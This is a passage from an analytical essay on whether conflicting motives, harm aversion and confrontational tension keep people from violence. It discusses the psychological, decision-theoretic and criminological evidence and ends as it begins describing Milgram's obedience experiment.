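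Mark Muraven, a psychologist who helped found research on ego depletion, uses a similar idea in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) to argue that conflicting goals help to prevent people from acting irrationally or harming themselves and others. A person who pursues one goal has to suppress the rest, and Muraven thinks that this suppression weakens with time, so the neglected goals return before the person goes too far. His evidence concerns how people choose and switch between goals, not how often they hurt anyone. The multi-laboratory results suggest that such fatigue is weak, at least over a few minutes. And if suppression does weaken with time, it should release suppressed rage as well as suppressed pity.

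### From snacks to grave acts

The Würzburg study contains almost no evidence about violence. Only eight of its 7,827 reports described a desire to be aggressive. Aggression wasn't on the list of desires that participants chose from, so they had to type it in, and some may not have bothered or may not have wanted to admit it. Even if participants had held back all eight times, the true failure rate could still be about 30 per cent.

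The failure rate for ordinary desires can't simply carry over to killing. If a man seriously wanted to kill someone on ten occasions, and each time tried to resist but had a 17 per cent chance of failing, he would have about a 16 per cent chance of getting through all ten without killing anyone. Either people resist serious wishes to kill far more reliably than they resist snacks, or one of the rival explanations, such as lack of desire or means, accounts for most of the rarity of murder. People also have less reason to resist a snack, because they can eat less tomorrow and hardly anyone thinks eating it is a terrible wrong.

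Some evidence suggests that self-control matters for more serious conduct. A study in Dunedin, New Zealand, followed about a thousand people from birth and found that those with poor self-control as children were more likely to have a criminal conviction by age 32. But most convictions are for much lesser crimes than murder. The studies of everyday self-control suggest two explanations for the difference in conviction rates. The more disciplined people may have resisted criminal desires better, or they may have avoided the friends, quarrels and drinking that give rise to those desires.

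The everyday results may be a better guide to when restraint fails. In *Everyday temptations*, personality mostly affected what people wanted and whether they felt conflict about it. Whether they resisted and whether they gave in depended relatively more on the situation, including how much they had drunk, who was with them and whether other people were already doing what they wanted to do. Huck likewise protected Jim when they were alone on the river but helped to torment him once Tom Sawyer was there.

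## When motives oppose each other, what decides whether the act is prevented?

Huck Finn had the same two motives when he set out to betray Jim and when, minutes later, he lied to protect him. Predicting what someone will do therefore requires knowing both his motives and the arbitration rule that turns them into one act. Some motives never conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that someone can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night without the two moods being at odds. Such a man's romantic motives do not restrain him when he fights.

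### One choice under four rules

In a hypothetical case, an ambitious colonel can either seize power by ordering his troops to fire on a crowd or leave the army and run for parliament. Three motives affect his choice. Each has a positive score for an act it favours and a negative score for an act it opposes.

| Motive | Fire on the crowd | Run for parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | +10 | +4 |
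| Compassion | −8 | +1 |
| Fear | −3 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 5 |

If the colonel adds up his motives' scores, he runs for parliament. He does the same if every motive has a veto, because compassion and fear both oppose shooting. If the strongest motive wins, he gives the order to fire, since ambition scores 10 and compassion 8. If the motives take turns controlling what he does, he gives the order when the chance comes during ambition's turn.

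The next table shows what happens under each rule if his ambition to seize power grows or if he stops feeling compassion for the crowd.

| Rule | Original scores | Ambition to seize power rises to 17 | Compassion for the crowd falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Parliament, 5 to −1 | Shooting, 6 to 5 | Shooting, 7 to 5 |
| Veto | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament, because of fear |
| Winner-takes-all | Shooting | Shooting | Shooting |
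| Taking turns | Shooting if ambition is in charge | Shooting if ambition is in charge | Shooting if ambition is in charge |

Weighing restrains the colonel only within limits. His ambition might reach 17 if his allies offered him the presidency instead of a ministry, and his compassion might disappear if his officers convinced him that everyone in the crowd was a traitor. Compassion can restrain him without fear, because parliament still wins by 5 to 2 when fear is removed. But the veto in the last column depends on fear alone. If he fears only prison, his fear isn't inner restraint and would end once he was sure of winning.

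Whether he shoots also depends on his alternatives. If he can't run for parliament, he must choose between shooting, which scores −1, and doing nothing, which scores 0. An ambition score of 12 would then be enough to make him shoot. Abolishing parliament would therefore make him more dangerous without changing any of his motives.

A veto protects the crowd best, but a person could hardly function if every motive had one. If he had twenty motives and each independently opposed 5 per cent of possible acts, only 36 per cent of acts would pass all twenty. A veto can also be fatal. Schelling describes a film in which a giant clam traps a fisherman's thumb as the tide rises, and the fisherman cuts the thumb off. Someone whose horror of self-mutilation had a veto would have drowned. People probably have inner vetoes against only a few kinds of act, if they have any. Ainslie's theory allows for none,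 while Minsky's suppressors could work as vetoes.

### Why a frightened rat stops half-way

The American psychologist Neal Miller developed a theory of conflict from experiments on rats. He trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food, then gave them an electric shock at the goal. On later runs they tended to go part of the way and stop, as the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* describes. The stronger the shock had been, the further from the goal they stopped.

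Miller (1951), in *Comments on Theoretical Models*, explained this with five assumptions:

1. The tendency to approach a goal is stronger the nearer the animal is to it.
2. The tendency to avoid something it fears is also stronger the nearer it is.
3. Avoidance rises more steeply with nearness than approach does.
4. More hunger or more fear raises the strength of the matching tendency at every distance.
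5. When two incompatible responses conflict, the stronger one occurs.

Under the fifth assumption, the stronger tendency alone determines what the rat does, yet its behaviour looks like a compromise. Suppose that at a distance of d metres, approach has a strength of 12 − d and avoidance has a strength of 20 − 3d. At six metres, approach is stronger (6 against 2), so the rat advances. At two metres, avoidance is stronger (14 against 10), so it retreats. The two are equal at four metres, so it stops there.

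Judson Brown tested the first four assumptions in 1948 by measuring how hard rats pulled. He trained one group to run down an alley to food and another to avoid the place in the same alley where they had received shocks. Each rat wore a harness attached to a device that recorded its pull in grams when Brown stopped it at a chosen point. Both the pull towards food and the pull away from the place of the shock were stronger when the rats were nearer, but the pull away increased more rapidly with nearness. Stronger shocks in training increased the pull away at both the near and the far point, and longer food deprivation increased the pull towards food.

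Each group of Brown's rats had learned only to approach or only to avoid, so the rats were not in conflict. Miller reports that in other experiments, animals with both tendencies came closer to the feared goal when experimenters made them hungrier or less afraid.

Strengthening the rat's approach motive leaves it more afraid than weakening its avoidance, even when both bring it equally close. In the example, adding 4 to approach at every distance moves the stopping point from four metres to two, where avoidance has a strength of 14. Subtracting 4 from avoidance also moves the stopping point to two metres, but avoidance there is only 10. Both values are higher than the 8 at the original stopping point. Miller used this to explain why therapists do better by reducing a patient's fears than by urging the patient on, and why patients sometimes show more fear after treatment has begun to work.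 It also means that someone who shows great dread of an act may be very close to committing it.

If approach rises by more than 8, the two lines no longer cross and the rat goes all the way to the food, even though it is more afraid there than it was at four metres.

### Does getting closer to an act restrain people?

Miller extended nearness to cover time as well as distance. If that is right, a man could calmly plan a killing for weeks and then lose his nerve on the doorstep, and few of the many people who made such plans would carry them out.

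This depends on avoidance rising faster than approach, and Miller's own explanation suggests it won't always. Hunger comes mostly from inside the body, so it changes little as the rat moves. Fear of the shock is learned, so it fades as the rat moves away from things that remind it of the shock. Miller and Edward Murray tested this by comparing rats that pulled away out of fear alone with rats that were receiving shocks during the test. The rats acting on fear alone pulled harder than the shocked rats in the original alley, but less hard in an unfamiliar one.

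Rage at an enemy may be more like the rats' fear than their hunger, because it can flare up at the sight of him. If rage rises more steeply than reluctance, the example is reversed, and the man stays away while he is more than four metres from his enemy but attacks once he comes closer. Ainslie's hyperbolic curve makes a similar prediction for temptations. Miller admitted that avoidance might not always fall off faster with distance than approach does.

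Wirth's *Attracted by rewards* gives another reason for caution. It studied the paths of people's movements towards targets. Distracting stimuli associated with gains pulled the movements towards them. Stimuli associated with losses affected how quickly people started to move, but didn't push their movements away. Small gains and losses in a laboratory are very different from killing, but the result shows that human avoidance doesn't always work like a rat's fear of a shock.

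Alcohol can weaken one side of a conflict more than the other. John Conger found that it reduced how hard frightened rats pulled away from the place where they had been shocked more than it reduced how hard hungry rats pulled towards food. Hungry rats that had been shocked at their food were also more likely to return to it after an injection of alcohol than after one of salt water. If alcohol affects people similarly, a drunk man may do something he has wanted to do for years because alcohol has temporarily weakened his motive not to.

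Restraint may also protect one victim while putting another at risk. Miller and Doris Kraeling set up a conflict in rats in one place and then tested them in a somewhat similar place. The rats were more likely to approach the dangerous goal there, as the theory predicts if avoidance weakens more than approach when the surroundings change. Miller compared this to a person who takes out his aggression on a scapegoat. A man who can't bring himself to hit his father may find it easier to hit a stranger who resembles him.

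The conflict itself may also stop a person from acting. Corr (2013), in *Approach and Avoidance Behavior*, reviews evidence for one system that handles avoidance and escape and another that inhibits behaviour when goals conflict. The second system could make someone hesitate even when the motive for acting is stronger. But hesitation is temporary, and under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, a long conflict may let a third motive take over.

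### When the motives are never present together

Miller's rat feels hunger and fear at the same time. Schelling was more interested in people who behave as if two selves were "alternately in command". He says a person ordinarily treats changing moods evenhandedly, as a referee would, but in these cases there is no referee. The self now in charge has strong preferences about what will happen when the other takes over, but can't stay to enforce them.

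Schelling concluded that such selves play a strategic game against each other. They can hardly bargain, because they are never present together and have no mediator. So a person may refuse to keep a gun, sleeping pills or car keys in the house, even though they would be convenient most of the time. Schelling also lists keeping the children out of the house, presumably for people who are afraid of harming them.

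He was cautious about whether the selves are real, and claimed only that viewing people this way can be useful. His examples include anger, revenge, patriotism and religious fervour, in which certain values briefly dominate all the others. Extremism researchers use the term "motivational imbalance" for a state in which one need dominates and the limits set by a person's other needs are relaxed.

Schelling doubted that anyone could weigh the claims of such selves against each other. His main example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*, who begs his crew not to burn the stump of his leg. They hold him down and cauterise it anyway, and afterwards he shows no resentment. Schelling first thought the crew were obviously right. Then he noticed that he was judging while in no pain, and that he couldn't say whether an hour of extreme pain was worse than losing the rest of a life. He concluded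 that he was only siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

This is a problem for the colonel's scores too, because adding them assumes that a point of ambition is worth the same as a point of compassion. Brain scans by Kable and Glimcher suggest that people value payments at different delays on a single scale, but those experiments did not test motives such as compassion.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

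Suppose that motives can only rank a person's options and can't score them on a common scale. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voters who can only rank their options face a difficulty. When there are at least two voters and three options, no method of combining their rankings into one consistent ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
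- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

In their 1986 chapter *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, the economist Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to one person, treating that person's separate points of view as the voters. Goethe's Faust complained of having two souls in his breast. The economics blogger Vienneau (2009) quotes Otto von Bismarck's reply that he himself had "a whole squabbling crowd".

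The colonel's case illustrates the difficulty if he can also resign and go home, and if pride replaces fear. Ambition ranks shooting first, parliament second and resigning third. Compassion ranks parliament first, resigning second and shooting third. Pride ranks resigning first, shooting second and parliament third, because it puts resigning above fighting for a position, and taking power by force above begging for votes.

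If the majority of the colonel's three motives decides, shooting beats parliament, parliament beats resigning, and resigning beats shooting, each by two to one. His choice then depends on the order in which he considers the options. If he first compares parliament with resigning, parliament wins, but then loses to shooting. If he first compares shooting with resigning, resigning wins, but then loses to parliament. An adviser could therefore lead him to a massacre by raising shooting last.

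The theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, and a particular person's motives may never form such a cycle. One way to avoid inconsistency is to let a single motive always decide, but then the others provide no restraint. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List proves a related result about groups whose members each judge options along several dimensions. Such groups risk being dominated by one dimension as well as by one member. Another way to avoid inconsistency is to use the strength of each motive as well as its ranking, but that again requires a common scale.

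### Momentary acts and long projects

How well any of these rules can prevent an extreme act depends partly on how long the act takes, which can range from seconds to months. Schelling (1978) observed in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that the wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the other self's plans.

Suppose a man's restraint against a violent act lapses on 1 per cent of days, and that each day is independent. His chance of getting through a year without a lapse is 0.99^365, or about 3 per cent, so he has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one lapse. Whether anyone dies depends on whether he has a weapon and a victim within reach at the time.

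Suppose another man has a violent project that he must agree to on 30 successive days, with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing each day. His chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Although his opposing motives win on only one day in ten, and the first man's win on 99 days in a hundred, his project is much more likely to be prevented than the first man's lapse.

That advantage exists only if one refusal ends the project. If a refusal only delays it by a day, he will get the 30 days of agreement he needs in about 33 days on average. A plotter who destroys his plans when he feels remorse is therefore much less dangerous than one who keeps them.

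Both calculations also assume that what a person does one day is independent of what he does the next, which is rarely true. If the same 1 per cent of men lapse every day and the other 99 per cent never do, the average daily rate is still 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the men lapse during the year. Similarly, if the same 90 per cent of plotters agree every day and the rest never agree, 90 per cent of projects succeed. The same daily averages can therefore occur whether inner conflict stops almost every project or very few.

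People can create this kind of dependence deliberately. A man who gives his gun to a neighbour on Monday makes a lapse on Tuesday less dangerous. But a man can also make it harder to abandon a plan by swearing an oath, telling his friends or cutting off his way back. If such a commitment raises his chance of agreeing to continue each day from 90 to 99 per cent, his chance of completing a 30-day plan rises from 4 to 74 per cent. Schelling worried that if the law enforced people's promises to themselves, the wrong self might make the first binding promise and use it to protect its power to beat the children.

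The law he described gives little help to either side. As he put it, Dr Jekyll can ask to be locked up, but when Mr Hyde asks to come out, the people holding him have to let him go. The law often imposes a delay, which can defeat an impulsive self that doesn't stay in control long enough. If the first man had to want the act on three successive days, his yearly risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. But if his rages last a week, a three-day delay will make little difference.

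Self-deception has the opposite effect because it reduces the number of times a person really faces the decision. If the man with the 30-day project thinks about what he is doing on only three days and carries on automatically on the others, his chance of finishing is 73 per cent. He might do this by treating each day's work as a minor errand, such as hiring a van or renting a garage. His compassion could be as strong as ever, but little would trigger it until the last day.

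### How evidence could tell the rules apart

Researchers could distinguish weighing from a veto by raising the reward for a harmful act. If people weigh their motives, more of them should act as the reward grows, just as the colonel acts when his ambition reaches 17. If one motive can veto the act, some people should refuse however large the reward is. An experiment can't offer an unlimited reward, so a few refusals would be weak evidence of a veto. Refusals that stayed equally common over a wide range of rewards would be good evidence.

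Weak objections provide a test of winner-takes-all. Suppose a desire of strength 10 faces three objections of strength 4. Together the objections outweigh the desire by 12 to 10, but if only the strongest motive counts, they have no effect. Giving people several minor reasons against an act should restrain them if they add up their motives, but not if the strongest motive wins. If control alternates between motives, the same person should decide differently at different times given the same facts, and a delay should prevent many acts even when nobody uses it to argue with him.

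Distress is harder to interpret. It shows that a person has a motive against the act, but Miller's model predicts great fear both in an animal that stops just short of the goal and in one that reaches it. Researchers would need to compare people's distress before they acted or refused, because someone who has refused may soon feel better.

Extreme acts that take a long time to carry out are especially useful for testing whether inner conflict restrains people. If it is a strong restraint, people who complete such acts should often have done something to keep their other motives from interfering, such as taking an oath, cutting off old friends or avoiding thoughts of the victims. If most of them took no such steps and slept well throughout, they probably had few opposing motives to begin with.

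People who stop partway can also leave evidence, as when someone buys a weapon, drives to a house and then goes home. Researchers who find such cases still have to establish why the person turned back, since a locked door or a passing police car would have had the same result as a change of mind.

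## Does reluctance to hurt others stop people from killing?

Far more people think about killing someone than ever take steps to do it. In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets published two surveys that asked a total of 760 American undergraduates to describe the last time they thought about killing someone. According to *Do Humans Have Evolved Homicide Mechanisms?* (2023), 79 per cent of the men and 58 per cent of the women reported at least one homicidal fantasy. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss later led a study of 5,000 people, which the University of Texas at Austin (2005) called the largest of its kind. His book put the figures at 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women, according to Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed as 'bullshit'*.

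Killing is rare. Medical Xpress' *New research by criminologist shows a significant connection* (2018) reports roughly 50 homicides a day in the United States. At that rate, in a population of about 330 million and assuming one killer per victim, about one person in 300 kills somebody in 60 years of adult life. If two-thirds of people have had a homicidal fantasy, about 200 people have had one for every person who kills.

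That gap doesn't prove that the other 199 restrained themselves, because a fantasy is not necessarily a desire. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb found that most students' fantasies followed a frustrating or threatening incident and involved weapons such as guns, knives and clubs. A student who pictures shooting a rude flatmate may not want him to die. The numbers also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male* cites a large American sample of emergency department visits in which only 0.25 per cent involved homicidal thoughts.

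It is more informative to ask how far people went. *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* reports these answers from 5,726 Chinese school students:

| | All | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought about murder | 9.9% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Made a plan | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Prepared | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Made an attempt | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

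If everyone who reported a later step had also taken the earlier ones, 28 per cent of the students who thought about murder planned one, nearly half of the planners prepared, and nearly half of those who prepared made an attempt. Most of the students therefore stopped at the thought, which may simply have passed. Those who wanted to kill enough to make a plan were less likely to stop at each later step. Boys had about 1.7 times the girls' odds of thinking about murder but about seven times their odds of attempting it. The girls may have been more reluctant to kill, had weaker desires to do it, or had fewer weapons. An attempt rate of 600 in 100,000 is so far above any normal murder rate that some of these students were probably exaggerating or had done something much less serious.

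### Pretend murders in a laboratory

Psychologists use the term harm aversion for a person's reluctance to hurt others, even when hurting them would have no bad consequences for that person. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues looked for physical signs of it in 108 people, divided into three groups. One group carried out five pretend acts of violence, another watched someone else carry them out, and the third did harmless things that took similar physical effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

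People in the first group hit a man's shin with a hammer, though he had a pipe under his trouser leg. They also fired a replica handgun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, smashed a rubber hand with a rock and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that nobody would be hurt. Before each act, they held the hammer, gun or other object for a minute and thought about using it.

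The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow and tends to go up under unpleasant stress. Before the acts, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in the harmless group. Individual readings varied so much that the groups overlapped considerably. The researchers also lost the readings of 33 people because of equipment failures and other problems.

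Concern for the victim should have affected performers and watchers equally, since both expected the same thing to happen to him. Cushman and colleagues therefore concluded that people are averse to violent actions themselves, as well as to their results. They think children learn this aversion because hitting so often goes together with crying. But the performers may also have felt awkward doing something so bizarre in front of an experimenter, and nobody would feel awkward cutting a cardboard loaf.

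Only one participant refused to take part in the simulated violence. The others knew it was fake and had little reason to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether the same aversion would stop a real attack. It does suggest that the aversion might fail when an act doesn't look or feel like violence. Cushman and colleagues suspect that signing an order for torture or pressing a button to release a bomb may not trigger it for this reason.

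People's statements about harming someone are a poor guide to what they do, even in a simulation. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) put people in virtual-reality dilemmas where they could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants using a device that let them feel themselves pushing sacrificed the one person more readily than questionnaire answers would suggest.

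### The price of a stranger's pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) paired 160 adults anonymously and had one person in each pair make about 150 choices between sums of money and numbers of painful electric shocks. A typical choice was between £10 with seven shocks and £15 with ten. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half the choices and to the other person in the rest. The researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold and carried out one of the choices at the end.

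People gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare a stranger, according to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. They knew that their choices would stay secret, so fear of disapproval or revenge is unlikely to explain why they put a higher price on the stranger's shocks. The same people gave only about a fifth of their winnings to charity, which suggests that they were not simply generous.

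The result is good evidence that people have a motive against causing pain, but it also shows that they will cause pain for enough money. In the example above, three more shocks earn an extra £5, or about £1.67 each. A decider who wants at least 50p per extra shock would take the £15.

The researchers describe such choices with a formula. In its simplest form, the value of the more painful option is

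ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ is the strength of harm aversion. A person with a κ of 0 accepts any number of shocks for any profit. With money in pounds, a κ of one-third gives a price of 50p per shock. Only a κ of 1 would amount to a veto. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, found that a version of the formula that also allowed for people's dislike of losses correctly predicted about 84 per cent of choices. People therefore seem to weigh mild pain against small sums. They might still have a veto against killing, which nobody could test with £20.

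The 2015 experiment also changed the strength of the restraining motive. Some of the 89 volunteers took citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, and the rest took a placebo. The price of a shock to the stranger was 44p on the placebo and 73p on the drug, and people on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger over the session. The drug also made them more averse to shocks for themselves, so it doesn't seem to act specifically on concern for others. But the money and the secrecy stayed the same, so the change is what one would expect if harm aversion restrains people.

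Larger rewards can overcome this reluctance. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or prevent a shock to someone they had just met. Participants watched his hand react on video, though he was an actor and the footage was prerecorded. At the end, they could press a button that would multiply their remaining money by up to ten. All 20 kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. In another group, who only imagined the situation, 7 per cent said they would keep any.

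People's extra concern for others also depends on whether they stand to gain or lose money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, repeated the shock experiment with 80 people and found the usual preference for sparing strangers when participants could gain money. The preference disappeared when the alternative to shocks was losing money. So a man who hurts someone to keep what he already has may feel less reluctance than one who does it to gain something. Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found that people were less willing to suffer pain for somebody else's benefit than for their own.

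These experiments leave out most of what leads to killing. The people making the choices had nothing against the stranger, who had agreed to receive shocks that would do no lasting damage. A killer may want his victim to suffer, in which case the pain is a reason to kill. No experiment has measured how strongly harm aversion restrains someone who hates the victim.

### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

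Battle comes closer to that test. Soldiers have weapons, orders to use them and an enemy who is trying to kill them, and they needn't expect punishment for killing him. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and army historian, claimed that most of them still didn't shoot. By his figures, as given in American Heritage, no more than a fifth of American infantry in combat, and generally as few as 15 per cent, had ever fired their weapons. Marshall blamed isolation and fear, but he also thought that ordinary men had an inner resistance to killing.

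Marshall said the figure came from interviews with groups of soldiers soon after a battle. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's men against fire*, describes these interviews as informal and open-ended. Historians began to examine the claim in the 1980s, in works such as Spiller (1988), *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. John Westover, who usually attended the interviews, didn't remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks also lack the counts he would have needed to calculate such a precise ratio. HistoryNet reports convincing evidence that he made up the figure.

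It is unclear what the figure refers to, because Marshall also gave 15 per cent as the share of men who fired in an average day's action. If each man had a 15 per cent chance of firing on any day, independent of other days, about 80 per cent would have fired at least once within ten days of fighting.

Marshall later found that close to 100 per cent of American infantrymen fired in Vietnam. Dave Grossman, a former army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that new training methods had overcome the natural resistance to killing. Engen (2023), a Canadian military historian, considers Grossman's heavy reliance on Marshall a serious weakness. If Marshall had no data for the Second World War, there may have been no great rise in firing rates for the training to explain. Cushman and colleagues nevertheless cite Grossman for the claim that trained soldiers often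 miss on purpose.

Better evidence suggests that far more soldiers fired. The Canadian army gave infantry officers questionnaires about their battle experience during the war. Engen studied more than 150 completed questionnaires for his book *Canadians Under Fire* (2009) and found no sign that most men had failed to fire. Some officers even complained that their men fired too much. In a survey by the American defence analyst Russell Glenn, Vietnam veterans estimated that roughly four in five of their comrades fired in a typical fight. Officers and veterans may remember their own side too favourably, but both researchers based their findings on responses they could count.

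The share of soldiers who fire their weapons would be a poor measure of reluctance to kill even if it were accurate. A soldier may not shoot because he has no target or doesn't want to give away his position, and a soldier who does shoot may deliberately aim high. Some soldiers may have spared an enemy they could have killed, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that four out of five did.

### Tension before an attack, and frenzy when it breaks

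The American sociologist Randall Collins explains people's hesitation to attack each other differently. In photographs and videos of fights, he noticed that people look angry while they bluster at a distance but afraid at the moment they become violent. He calls this confrontational tension. *Randall Collins on Sex and Violence* (Hely, 2024) quotes a summary of his work in which he attributes the tension more to the confrontation itself than to fear of injury. People who are face to face normally respond to each other's emotions, and Collins thinks it is hard to attack someone while doing that.

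Collins (2009), in *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, argues that the tension of confrontation makes most violence come to nothing or go wrong. Successful attackers have to get around this tension, for example by picking a weak victim, attacking from a distance, deceiving the victim until the last moment, concentrating on technique, or fighting by agreed rules in front of an audience. A hired killer who chats pleasantly to his target before shooting him from behind avoids the confrontation that would make him tense.

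This tension is an inner restraint, but it isn't concern for the victim and may be more like stage fright. It would do little to stop a poisoner or someone who leaves a bomb on a train.

Collins also thinks the same tension can lead to atrocities. If one side suddenly shows weakness, perhaps because a man falls or turns to run, the other may rush at it and keep attacking long after winning. Collins calls this "forward panic". He told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that it involves a compulsion strong enough to overwhelm higher brain function. Soldiers who had spent a day under great tension might therefore kill prisoners whom calmer men would have led away. On this account, a strong inner barrier prevents many attacks but makes some of those that happen worse.

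Collins has better evidence that people hesitate before violence than he has for why they do. Viewers can't tell from a frightened face whether a man is afraid of the confrontation, of injury or of what he is about to do, and cameras mostly record public fights, not murders at home. Collins also lists so many ways round the tension that one of them can explain almost any successful attack afterwards. A fairer test would compare attackers with the same weapons and grievance to see whether those who had to face their victims gave up more often. Collins also used Marshall's figures in his 2008 book *Violence*, so that part of his case has the same weakness as Grossman's.

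### People with little reluctance to lose

If harm aversion keeps most people from killing, people who have little of it should kill much more often. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of empathy and often impulsiveness. Donaldson (2026) reports that 10 to 30 per cent of people convicted of homicide meet the criteria for psychopathy, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population.

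If one person in 300 kills during adult life, as estimated earlier, and convicted killers are typical of all killers, then between one in 30 and one in ten people with psychopathy would kill someone. That is 11 to 42 times the rate among everyone else, but at least nine in ten people with psychopathy would still never kill. If everybody became equally callous and nothing else changed, murder would be 10 to 30 times as common. Most people would still never murder anyone, so something other than reluctance to hurt others must stop them.

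Even that increase probably overstates the effect of harm aversion, because people with psychopathy differ from others in more than their reluctance to hurt people. They are often impulsive and drawn to excitement, which may get them into more quarrels and give them more reasons to attack someone. According to the University of Oxford's account of the shock experiment, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm both themselves and others, so they may be less sensitive to harm of any kind.

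Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which has a maximum score of 40. *Psychopathic killers* (Fox and DeLisi, 2019) combined 22 studies covering 2,603 homicide offenders and found an average score of 21.2. The University of South Florida, where Fox worked, compares this with 5.2 for American adults and the usual American threshold for psychopathy of 30. It also reports a correlation of 0.68 between psychopathy and homicide.

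The comparison with ordinary adults is misleading, however, because juvenile delinquency and committing many kinds of crime raise the checklist score. Male prisoners in North America average about 22 whatever their crime, so the killers in these studies scored much like other prisoners. The score may therefore reflect who ends up in prison more than who kills. Killers also differ greatly from one another. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance notes that sexual killers scored highest, and PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising level of heterogeneity in psychopathy* reports wide variation even among murderers on death row.

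### When disease or injury removes it

Brain disease can change people who have lived for decades without committing a crime. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and often makes patients cold and tactless before it affects their memory. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies, found criminal behaviour in more than half of these patients, compared with about 10 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers count offences ranging from theft and traffic violations to sexual advances and violence. Across the dementias, such behaviour was more common than in the general population early in the disease and less common later, perhaps because patients were no longer capable of it.

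Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, gave a version of Crockett's task to 23 patients with frontotemporal dementia and 20 with Alzheimer's. The patients knew that nobody would receive a shock. Those with frontotemporal dementia were less averse to harming both others and themselves. Relatives or other informants reported potentially criminal behaviour in 91 per cent of the frontotemporal patients and 20 per cent of the Alzheimer's patients.

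Across both groups, patients with less aversion to harming others broke more rules, for example by lying or stealing, but were no more aggressive than the other patients. One would expect the opposite if harm aversion mainly restrained violence, although 43 patients are too few to rule out a modest link between harm aversion and aggression. The frontotemporal group was also younger than the Alzheimer's group and had more men (91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent). The researchers could adjust for these differences only statistically.

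Wounds do sudden damage of a similar kind. The Vietnam Head Injury Study followed American veterans, most of whom had a penetrating brain injury, for about 50 years. The researchers had the unusual advantage of intelligence scores from before the injuries, according to *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs*. *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia* reports an early finding that veterans with damage only to the frontal lobes tended to show about 10 per cent more aggressive and violent behaviour than those with other head injuries or none. Most of this was verbal. In the original 1996 report, Jordan Grafman and colleagues found that physical assaults were less common than angry confrontations.

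Studies that start with murderers give a more alarming picture. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Related Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes* cites one in which 64.5 per cent of murderers had signs of frontal lobe dysfunction. But lawyers have a reason to send clients who seem brain-damaged for examination, which may inflate the figure. It also doesn't measure how many people with damaged frontal lobes go on to kill.

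Seena Fazel and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by using Swedish national records to follow people after a brain injury. About 9 per cent later committed a violent crime, a category far broader than homicide. Their odds were roughly three times those of the general population but only twice those of their uninjured siblings, so family background explains part of the difference. *Violent Crime, Epilepsy, and Traumatic Brain Injury* adds that the link also weakened, but did not disappear, when the researchers accounted for drug and alcohol abuse. People who drink heavily and get into fights are more likely to injure their heads and to hurt somebody else.

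## Why do people who are troubled by cruel orders often obey them?

Some people harm others even though they are as reluctant as ever to do it, and they are visibly distressed while they do it. Their behavior directly tests the claim that inner conflict restrains people from extreme acts, because observers can see that the opposing motive is present but doesn't stop them.

In experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram observed people obeying cruel orders that troubled them. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Milgram paid each man $4.50 for turning up and told him the money was his whatever happened next. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant posing as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the teacher and the accountant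 the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist and gave the teacher a sample shock of 45 volts.

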